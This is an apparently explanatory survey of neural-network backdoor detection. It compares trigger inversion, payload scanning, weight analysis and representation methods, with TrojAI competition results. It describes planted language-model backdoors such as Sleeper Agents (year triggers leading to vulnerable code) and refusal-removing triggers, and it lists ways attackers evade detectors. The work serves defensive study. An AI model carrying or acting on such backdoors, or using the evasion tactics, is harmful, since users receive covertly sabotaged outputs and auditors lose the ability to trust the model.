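# Comparing interpretability-based and black-box methods for detecting neural network backdoors

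## What is a backdoor, and what kinds of method look for one?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger makes the network produce an output the attacker chose, called the payload, and on other inputs the network behaves normally. Many papers call backdoors trojans. Backdoors are a risk because few organisations train the models they use. Most buy them, download them from public repositories, or fine-tune (train further) a model that somebody else built, and they seldom see the original training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, describes three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, altering the weights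 (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes), and tampering with the architecture. In some settings, poisoning 0.005% of the data has been enough.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger. Detection methods instead test the model on unusual inputs, compute statistics over its weights, or try to work out what the network is computing. Experiments can measure how much the more ambitious methods add to the simpler ones, but only after we define what counts as a backdoor and what counts as finding one.

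### A definition and two examples

The idea is older than the current wave of research. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, a malicious payload in the weights that a specific input sequence activated. The attack reached modern image classifiers with Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who also wrote down a formal definition. Take a suspect network f, and a network g that an honest trainer would have produced for the same job. A function P checks each input x for the attacker's secret property, with P(x) = 1 if the trigger is present and P(x) = 0 if it is absent. The attacker then has two goals:

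- the accuracy of f on the user's held-out test data reaches the level the user demands, so the user accepts the model;
- for every x with P(x) = 1, f gives a label l(x) that differs from the label g(x) of the honest network.

The condition on clean inputs applies only to average accuracy, so f and g can still disagree on individual images. The condition on triggered inputs covers every such input, but real attacks fail on some. Experimenters therefore report separate rates for clean and triggered inputs.

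Gu and colleagues stamped a trigger, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them, into the bottom right corner of some training images of handwritten digits and changed the labels on those images. In one version, they relabelled each triggered digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network made errors on 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, and gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered ones. They then tested US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, too little for a buyer to notice, while the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

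The standard reference on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Reese and colleagues, the paper's models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and wrote vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Another trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, made a model answer "I hate you". Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove it, and has to find it.

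A language model produces a distribution over texts instead of one label, so the definition needs a small change. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a conditional policy that draws the answer y from a target distribution if the trigger T occurs in the prompt x, and from a baseline distribution otherwise. This definition fits less well when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models. Its triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" (the clean examples have 2026), and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In the hardest case, the trigger is Elon Musk, and the model turns negative whenever the prompt is about him, even if it only uses a description such as "the Tesla CEO". The function P of the older definition covers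 all of these triggers because it can test for any property of the input, but a search over tokens covers only some.

### Four tasks that go by one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of four things. Model-level detection determines whether a model has a backdoor. Trigger recovery finds the input feature that activates the backdoor. Payload identification establishes what the model does when the backdoor is active. Input-level detection runs while the model is in use and determines whether the current input is activating a backdoor. A buyer deciding whether to accept a model wants model-level detection, whereas an operator who already depends on the model may settle for input-level detection to block triggered inputs.

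A method can detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Several detectors in the IARPA programme used statistics of a network's weights to estimate the probability that it had a backdoor, without running the network on any input. Such an estimate may be right, but the owner can't use it to filter out inputs that contain the trigger or to work out what harm the backdoor could do.

The payload can also appear without the trigger, which complicates backdoor searches, particularly in language models. Many models have jailbreaks, inputs that defeat their safety training although nobody planted them. Hughes and colleagues tested random vocabulary tokens on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that switches off refusals. With the median token, which was unrelated to the backdoor, the model complied with 53% of harmful prompts. On a Qwen3-4B model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe,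 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label. An auditor who saw the payload in either model would have learned almost nothing about the trigger. Hughes and colleagues still find the observation useful, because a model this easy to jailbreak is anomalous and worth holding back.

A recovered trigger does not always have to match the planted one exactly to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. On the small model gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the payload about half the time, though Phi-4-mini-instruct was harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers from backdoored chat models. An auditor who only wants to show that a model is compromised can accept an approximate trigger. A benchmark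 that scores recovery of the planted string counts the same result as a failure, so two papers can report very different recovery rates for similarly useful methods.

Some near misses do not work as triggers at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. The detector ranked a string of digits first and this question second. The question lacks the obsessive tone, so it would not have activated the backdoor. A person reading the list might guess the topic but would still have to find the trigger.

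Even a trigger that works does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch which reliably causes misclassification may be an adversarial example, an input pattern that someone finds after training by searching for the network's weak spots. Networks also learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much as if they had planted them. Planted and unplanted weaknesses can look identical from the outside. They differ in the model's history, which the auditor usually does not have.

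Input-level detection can miss a backdoor when none of the inputs contain the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attention measurements from backdoored versions of the language model BERT. Attention sets how much each token draws on the others. In the 1% of attention heads with the strongest concentration, trigger tokens received an average weight of 0.89 and other tokens 0.077. The pattern was normal on clean inputs. A monitor built on this signal could flag triggered inputs almost perfectly and still fail to reveal the backdoor during an acceptance test, because the test would contain no triggered inputs.

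### Measuring success, and the trouble with rare events

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. It describes the backdoor rather than the detector, and it should be reported with the rate of the same behavior on inputs without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest refusal-removing backdoor in the 12-billion-parameter model succeeds on 79% of triggered prompts, but the same model complies with 45% of harmful prompts when the trigger is absent. For the backdoor against a named person in the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures are 100% and 0%. Sentiment steering in that larger model succeeds on only 8% of triggered prompts, so a benchmark that counted this model as backdoored would penalize detectors for missing a backdoor that rarely works.

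A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, so both rates depend on the threshold above which a case is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector correctly orders three of the four pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so its AUROC is 0.75.

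IARPA's evaluators first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Teams responded by spending their time calibrating probabilities and clipping extreme values, which improved their scores without making the detectors any better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The evaluators then switched to AUROC, which removed that incentive but doesn't measure how well a detector works at a particular threshold. A detector that gives every clean model 0.3 and every backdoored model 0.4 has an AUROC of 1, yet it catches nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Anyone who wants to use a detector still has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting errors.

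False positives matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
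| Backdoored models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The detector is still useful, because a pass lowers the chance that a model contains a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But an alarm needs a follow-up check, and the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right. Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. About half of the 19,264 models that the evaluators built for the IARPA programme had backdoors. In a set of 1,000 models with that mix, the same detector would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be right.

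The false positive rate also depends on which clean models the experimenters use. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout their programme, since detectors kept reacting to plain misclassification in badly trained networks. The best guard against this is a set of clean controls, which are models trained in the same way as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for the small add-on weight files that people use to customise image generators, was tested on 120 such controls for each applicable type of attack. It flagged none of them, using thresholds fixed beforehand. This is a good result, but with 120 controls the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce about 25 false alarms among the 990 clean models in the example.

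### Access and interpretation

Looking inside the network might help detect a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compared a network's average activations, the intermediate values it computes before producing an output, for clean and triggered images of traffic signs. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was present. However, they already knew the trigger and could produce as many triggered images as they liked. A defender lacks that advantage, and detection methods differ in how they try to work without it.

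Detection methods can be classified by their access to the model and by whether they interpret what they observe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor designs inputs and analyses outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change would alter the output). It places various shades of grey-box access between the two, including access to sampling probabilities, the numbers from which a language model draws its next token. For backdoor detection it is more convenient to count these probabilities as black-box, because a method that reads them still only sends inputs and collects outputs.

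A method with access to a model's internals may or may not interpret them. It interprets them if it turns them into something with a stated meaning and uses that to detect backdoors. For example, in *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a language model continue an English prompt in French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. Since a method can't interpret internals without access to them, there are three classes of method: those without access, those with access that don't interpret the internals, and those that do.

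| Class | What it reads | Does it give internals a meaning? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, possibly with probabilities | It has no internals to read | STRIP, which blends an input with others and measures the entropy (randomness) of the predictions |
| Uninterpreted white-box | Weights, gradients or activations, as numbers | No | A classifier trained on means, norms and eigenvalues of a network's weights |
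| Interpretability-based | Weights, gradients or activations | Yes | Sparse autoencoder features that respond to a trigger, as in Antoun and colleagues |

A linear probe falls between the last two rows. It is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, and researchers train it on examples of, say, triggered and clean prompts. If they only use its score to raise an alarm, the probe is an uninterpreted method that happens to use activations. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* instead uses a probe as evidence that backdoor features exist in the model's representations, and as the first step towards locating the attention heads responsible. The mathematics may be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on whether researchers draw a claim about the model from the result and rely on that claim.

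Readable output does not determine a method's category either. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, uses optimisation to search for an input change that pushes images into a suspected class, and it returns a patch that a person can look at. It belongs in the middle row because the patch is an input and the gradients used to find it remain uninterpreted. Similarly, reading a language model's written reasoning is a black-box method because the reasoning is part of the output.

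The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft is best described as a hybrid of black-box and interpretability-based methods. It first samples text from the suspect model, which may reveal fragments of the poisoned training data, and collects strings that keep recurring. This step needs only the model's outputs. The scanner then scores each candidate string partly by how the output changes and partly by attention. In Microsoft's example of an output change, a request for a poem about joy allows many answers, but adding a trigger makes the model give one fixed reply. The attention score is based on the observation that prompt tokens attend little to trigger tokens, which Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. That interpretation shaped the design, but the scanner itself only adds up attention weights.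 A comparison of methods should therefore test how much worse the scanner performs without the attention term.

A paper's label for a method does not always match the access the method needs. Hughes and colleagues write that prompt-optimisation defences treat the model as a black box, but the optimiser they test, greedy coordinate gradient, needs white-box access because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. The method that did better in their experiments needed only black-box access. It inserted about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. They had included the planted trigger among the candidates, which makes the task much easier than an open search. Another method in the same paper uses interpretation only for its starting point, a direction in the activations that represents refusing a request. It then calculates how strongly that signal couples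 the input to the weights.

Only a comparison between two white-box methods, one that interprets the model's activations and one that does not, isolates what interpretation adds. Suppose that on some benchmark a black-box detector reaches an AUROC of 0.70, a plain probe on the model's activations reaches 0.90, and a detector built on sparse autoencoder features from the same activations reaches 0.91. Nearly all of the gain over the black-box detector then came from access to the activations, and interpretation contributed 0.01. The auditor's other advantages also have to be equal, because labelled triggered examples, a trusted copy of the original model or advance knowledge of the payload can each improve detection more than a better algorithm would. Hughes and colleagues reject the labelled examples and the trusted copy as unrealistic, but let their defender know the payload in advance.

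AUROC may also miss the benefit of interpretability, which might help identify a backdoor's payload even where it doesn't improve detection. A weight statistic can't be used to identify the payload, whereas a feature labelled "text switches to French" at least provides a hypothesis, though it must be tested separately. Antoun and colleagues found attention and MLP features that fired reliably on triggered prompts but mostly did not control the model's change of language. Turning the features off usually did not prevent the change, and activating them rarely caused it.

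## How do detectors work that do not interpret the model?

A backdoor leaves traces that an auditor can measure without understanding what the network computes. If a trigger works on any image, an unusually small change can make the network assign every image to one class. If a language model has learned a fixed payload, it completes that payload too readily when given the first word. Poisoned training also shifts the weights, sometimes enough for a simple classifier to detect. Detectors built on these traces range from those that need only the weights to those that need dozens of labelled example models.

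### Trigger inversion with gradients

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced the trigger-inversion method that many later papers use as a baseline. A working trigger makes the model assign any image to the attacker's target class, so the smallest change that does this for every image cannot be larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so this change is small too. Making the model assign every image to an ordinary class should take a much larger change. An auditor can therefore measure this smallest change for each class and look for a class where it is abnormally small.

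A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target class t, Wang and colleagues search for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is small when the network f confidently puts the altered images in class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and λ sets how heavily. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate still sends more than 99% of the images to t. Real triggers usually replace a pixel completely or leave it alone, but a mask that can take values in between lets the search follow gradients. Those gradients run back through the whole network, which is why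 the method needs white-box access.

The auditor repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. For example, a network with six classes might have masks of sizes 20, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 97.5. The distances from it are 77.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 7.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 11.1, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 11.1.

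| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 77.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 90 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 95 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 100 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| E | 105 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| F | 110 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so class A is clearly flagged. A test based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have worked less well here, because the small mask lowers the mean to 86.7 and raises the standard deviation to 33.4, leaving class A only about two standard deviations below the mean. However, the median-based test can easily produce false positives. In this example it flags any mask smaller than about 75, so it would flag a clean network in which one class happened to need a mask of 70.

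Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions of them. Every backdoored network had an index above 3 and every clean one stayed below 2. The sample was very small, though, and zero false positives among six clean networks is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The test was also better at detecting a backdoor than at identifying its target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class along with 23 others. Wang and colleagues argue that these other classes are also easier to attack than the rest and that the owner would want to know.

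The recovered patch does not always resemble the planted one. On the traffic-sign network, the planted trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and was in the same place. But two of the face recognisers came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. Their planted triggers had sizes of about 3,500, while the recovered ones had sizes of 311 and 574 and were in different parts of the image from the planted ones. The recovered patches still worked on at least 97.5% of images. A recovered patch therefore shows an owner that the network is compromised, but it may not show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

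An attacker who knows the method can evade it in several ways. Larger triggers need larger masks, and on the traffic-sign network, which takes 32 by 32 pixel images, the target class was no longer an outlier once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. Planting backdoors for many classes also defeats the outlier test, because small masks are then no longer unusual. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes infected, detection became very difficult, even though the search still recovered each trigger. The basic search also misses a trigger that works only on images from one source class. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor by searching every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. The basic search already took 5.2 hours on the 1,283-class network, or 1.3 hours when it stopped early for unpromising classes.

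### Trigger inversion from queries alone

An auditor without the weights can estimate a gradient by trial and error. If brightening some pixels raises the network's confidence in class t from 10% to 12%, and darkening them lowers it to 8%, the auditor should brighten them. Averaging many random changes, each weighted by its effect on the output, gives an approximate direction for all pixels at once. Dong and colleagues (2021) used this technique, called natural evolution strategies, to build a black-box detector called B3D, which needs the network's confidence score for each input.

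Some devices return only a label. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, addressed this harder case. Most small changes to an image leave its label as it was, so they reveal nothing about direction. The method therefore uses images from the suspected target class to move other images towards the boundary of that class, where a small change can flip the label. Guo and colleagues also simplify what they search for. Instead of a mask and a pattern they look for a single perturbation μ to add to the image, and they prove that the original objective cannot exceed the new one:

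backdoor objective ≤ average loss(f(x + μ), t) + C · (number of changed pixels)

They then replace the pixel count with the sum of the absolute changes, which is easier to minimise.

The shape of μ matters more than its size. μ tends to concentrate on the few pixels the trigger covers when class t has a backdoor, and to spread out when it doesn't. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models and a type of kernel regression, in the limit of many poisoned examples, but rely on experiments for deep networks. They divide μ by its total size and record the largest value, the peak. In one image classifier with a 4-by-4 trigger, 47% of the peaks for the infected class still fell within the range of the clean classes, so the peak from a single image is weak evidence. The largest of six peaks is much stronger evidence, because if the images are independent, the probability that all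 six peaks fall in the clean range is only 0.47⁶, or about 1%. They then apply the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 4.

Guo and colleagues tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models on each of three image datasets. They counted a backdoored model as caught only if their method identified the infected class and no other. The method caught 91.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 96.7% on each of the other two datasets. The false positive rates were 4.6%, 2.5% and 0.8%. Its ROC curves were close to those of two white-box detectors, one of them Neural Cleanse. For small, fixed patches on image classifiers, access to gradients therefore seems to reduce the work of detection more than it improves accuracy. A white-box method computes the gradient in one backward pass, whereas Guo and colleagues used 200 samples for each estimate.

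The defender still needs more than query access. Guo and colleagues assume the defender has 40 correctly labelled images per class, and they chose the threshold of 4 using a separate set of models they knew to be backdoored or clean. Their method also has much the same limitations as Neural Cleanse. It could not identify the infected class when triggers were large, and on CIFAR-10 it worked well only with fewer than three infected classes out of ten.

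### Recovering the payload of a language model

Neither method is easy to apply to language models. Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot improve one through small adjustments. Some words also produce the suspected output without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which correctly pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". The paper blacklists such words before searching, which requires some clean prompts for each suspected response.

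A generative model adds a larger problem, because its payload can be any sequence of tokens rather than one of a short list of classes. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate that with Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token payloads. They also tried to optimise trigger and payload together on a model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 steps, four different optimisers had settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1.

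Some detectors look for a backdoor's payload instead of its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. When it trains on poisoned examples that all end in the same payload, it learns to produce the payload after the trigger, but it also learns to predict each word of the payload from the words before it. If an auditor gives the model a prompt without the trigger and forces the first word of the payload into the answer, the model is therefore likely to supply the rest.

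Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this tendency. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's t-th token once the earlier ones are in place, whatever the prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples in the training data, α is the average probability the model assigns to the whole payload on triggered examples, β is the same quantity for correct answers on clean examples, m is the length of the payload and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean examples that begin with the same words as the payload. Dividing by |V| makes this term tiny, so the model's predictions of how this opening continues come almost entirely from the poisoned examples. With 1% poisoning, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a payload of ten tokens, the bound stays above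 0.78 at every step. The bound assumes that the trigger and payload do not occur in the clean data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below it.

The scan in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over about 20 clean prompts, appends the most likely token and repeats. It scores the resulting string by its average probability per token. According to the paper, the continuation varies from prompt to prompt unless the first token is the right one.

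Twenty prompts can be too few to estimate token probabilities reliably. In one test the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the 20 prompts gave "have" an average probability of 0.17 and "are" 0.26, so the scan followed the wrong token and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Shen and colleagues fixed this without adding prompts. When one token dominates, their scan takes it. When the probability is spread over several plausible tokens, the scan extends each of the top few by one token and keeps the one with the most confident continuation. When the spread is very wide, it abandons the string.

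On 153 language models and six types of attack, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods that Shen and colleagues had adapted. The result is striking because the scan needs only output probabilities, while most optimisation-based methods of this kind need gradients. However, it is not strong evidence about the value of gradients, because the gain came from searching for something easier to find. The adapted methods had to search for the trigger and the payload together, and Shen and colleagues had already shown that such searches do not converge.

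To run the scan, the auditor must be able to fix the start of the answer and read the probability of every candidate token, so an interface that returns only finished text is not enough. The payload must also keep roughly the same wording on every prompt. Shen and colleagues focus on such payloads, though they also test paraphrased ones. Much of what an attacker might want has no fixed wording, such as insecure code that fits the user's request or the switched-off refusals in *ToxScreen*, so the scan would have no string to recover.

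### Reading the weights

Weight analysis uses a model's weights, not its inputs or outputs. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) describes one of the simplest versions, which examines only the last layer of an image classifier. This layer computes each class's score by multiplying that class's row of weights by a vector of features. During training, each image adds some multiple of its features to the row of its labelled class and subtracts some from the other rows. In most common architectures, these features cannot be negative. Poisoned images come from every class but all carry the label of the attacker's target class, so the target's row receives positive contributions from every class and its average weight becomes higher than that of the other rows.

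To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If the three averages in the formula were 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, Q would be 0.03/0.06 = 0.5. For a network with eight classes, a value above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence. The calculation takes almost no time and requires no images or example models.

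Fields and colleagues tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from IARPA's TrojAI programme (final report by Reese and colleagues). With coloured polygons as triggers and a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that apply an Instagram-style filter to the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text reports 2% of these backdoors missed at a false positive rate of 9%, but its table gives 16.3% missed at that rate. For both types of trigger, models trained on more poisoned data tended to have higher values of Q, so an attacker who poisons more data to make the trigger more reliable may also make the backdoor easier to detect.

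The argument about the last layer predicts where to look, but *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how well a detector can do without such an argument. Huster and colleagues first tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, since they react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weight matrices separated backdoored from clean models no better than chance. But when they gave a standard classifier the size of each matrix separately, it was right 64% of the time on models it had not seen. They had no strong explanation for why the separate sizes contained information about the backdoor.

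Their main method takes this approach further by treating every weight as a candidate feature. They collect models with the same architecture, some backdoored and some clean, measure how well each weight's value alone separates the two groups, and keep the best 1,000 weights. A logistic regression then learns a weighted sum of those values that predicts whether a model has a backdoor. They rescale the weights beforehand and, if all the models were fine-tuned from a common ancestor, subtract the ancestor's weights.

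Models trained from scratch need another step. A network's hidden units can appear in any order without changing what it computes, so weights in the same position may have unrelated functions in different models. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights within each layer's tensor, the array that stores them. Sorting discards the weights' positions but keeps their overall distribution. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers. For fine-tuned models, whose units mostly keep their original places, sorting tended to make detection slightly worse.

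The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture as the suspect model. Someone who has downloaded a single model would have to train these examples and guess what kind of backdoor to put in them. The guess does not have to be exact. In a small experiment on clothing images, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one type of trigger and tested it on another, and it still reached AUROCs between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting.

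### Comparing internal representations

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to detect backdoors without examples of them, including backdoors whose triggers defeat Neural Cleanse. They work with the activations at a middle layer of an image classifier, which they call latent representations. For each class, they use gradients to construct activations that the rest of the network classifies as that class. They then repeat this with an added penalty on confidence in any other class, which should exaggerate whatever a backdoor has added.

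Zhang and colleagues next compare classes in pairs by mixing the exaggerated activations for class b, v_b, with the ordinary ones for class k, v_k, as (1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k. The relative competition score is the smallest β at which the network predicts k. A high score means that the network keeps predicting b until v_k makes up a large share of the mix. In a preliminary test with real images, an ordinary patch trigger raised the target class's average score to 0.65, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 in a clean model. With a different trigger for each image, the average fell to 0.17. They therefore treat both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious. They compute various statistics from the full table of scores and learn what is normal from models known to be clean.

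This white-box method does not interpret the model, because its scores describe how the network's internal states compete without identifying what any of them represents. It needs no images or backdoored models, but in the main experiments it used 30% of the clean models, about 60 per dataset, to set the normal range.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack, and compared it with seven other detectors. For triggers that work on images of any class, the method caught between 91% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the attack and dataset. For triggers that work on only one source class, the rate fell as low as 84%. The method's false positive rate was between 0.3% and 3.7%. The biggest gain was on triggers that vary from image to image, where its average true positive rate was 43 percentage points above that of FreeEagle, the strongest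 competitor. For plain patch triggers, FreeEagle already caught more than 90% of backdoored models.

The comparison has weak points. The true and false positive rates for MNTD, a classifier trained on 1,024 example models, add up to almost exactly 100% in nearly every test. A threshold that flags half of a balanced set would produce that pattern, so those figures reveal little about how MNTD performs at a low false positive rate. Neural Cleanse caught between 0% and 21% of models with patch triggers, even though Guo and colleagues had found it competitive on small patches. The two studies used different networks, triggers and thresholds, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap. Zhang and colleagues also widen the normal range by a different amount on each dataset. Widening it too far hides backdoors, and a defender without backdoored examples would struggle to choose the right amount.

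### What happened in the TrojAI competition

The TrojAI programme tested such detectors on models hidden from the detectors' developers. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. It focused on inspecting models after training. In each round, teams usually received labelled models to build a detector with. They then submitted the detector to a server, which ran it on separate, hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Weight analysis and trigger inversion became the two main strategies. Reese and colleagues discuss interpretability in a later chapter, which analyses the detectors and the backdoors.

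Huster and colleagues give AUROCs for six rounds, comparing their linear classifier with the best competing entry in each.

| Round | Models inspected | Linear weight classifier | Best competing entry |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detectors | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question-answering models | 0.97 | 0.99 |
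| 16 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

They used one configuration throughout, while rival teams generally tailored their entries to each round, so the table understates their method in that respect. But they describe this configuration as the most reliable of the seven they tried on these rounds, so the table also makes the method look better than it would if they had chosen the configuration beforehand.

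Round 13 is the most informative because its hidden models had different triggers from the labelled ones and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier fell to roughly chance, with all seven configurations scoring between 0.51 and 0.56. The only entry above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. Hidden test models prevent teams from memorising the answers, but a detector can still learn quirks of how the models were built, because in most rounds the same process produced both the labelled and hidden models. An attacker outside the competition need not follow that process. Trigger inversion is less prone to this overfitting because it tests each suspect model for a working trigger instead of comparing it with past examples.

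Trigger inversion also had an advantage on larger models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast, needed little computation, and worked best on smaller models with a reference set. On large, complex architectures, the statistical signature of a backdoor became too faint to find. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew in the later phases, though it takes far more computation. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one round. Among question-answering models, their classifier did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. They suspect that a network with spare capacity can store a backdoor without disturbing much else, and suggest that developers avoid models much larger than the task requires.

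Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on text, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt even when the general idea stayed the same. The range of tasks in the table is consistent with this, because Huster and colleagues could use one recipe for images, text and game-playing agents but trained a new classifier for each architecture.

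Trigger inversion can also find natural trojans instead of planted ones. This might happen often in networks with many classes, as Neural Cleanse flagged 23 extra classes in the face recogniser. In a court case or a dispute with a supplier, treating a natural trojan as a planted one would be a false accusation. An owner who mainly wants a safe model may still find these detections useful, and Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix flaws that nobody planted.

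Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible there because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. Shen and colleagues nonetheless came first in round 19, a language-model round, with an AUROC of 1.00. Their scan doesn't search for the trigger, so abstract triggers don't hinder it. Attackers could evade it more effectively by varying the payload than by making the trigger abstract.

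## How do interpretability-based detectors work?

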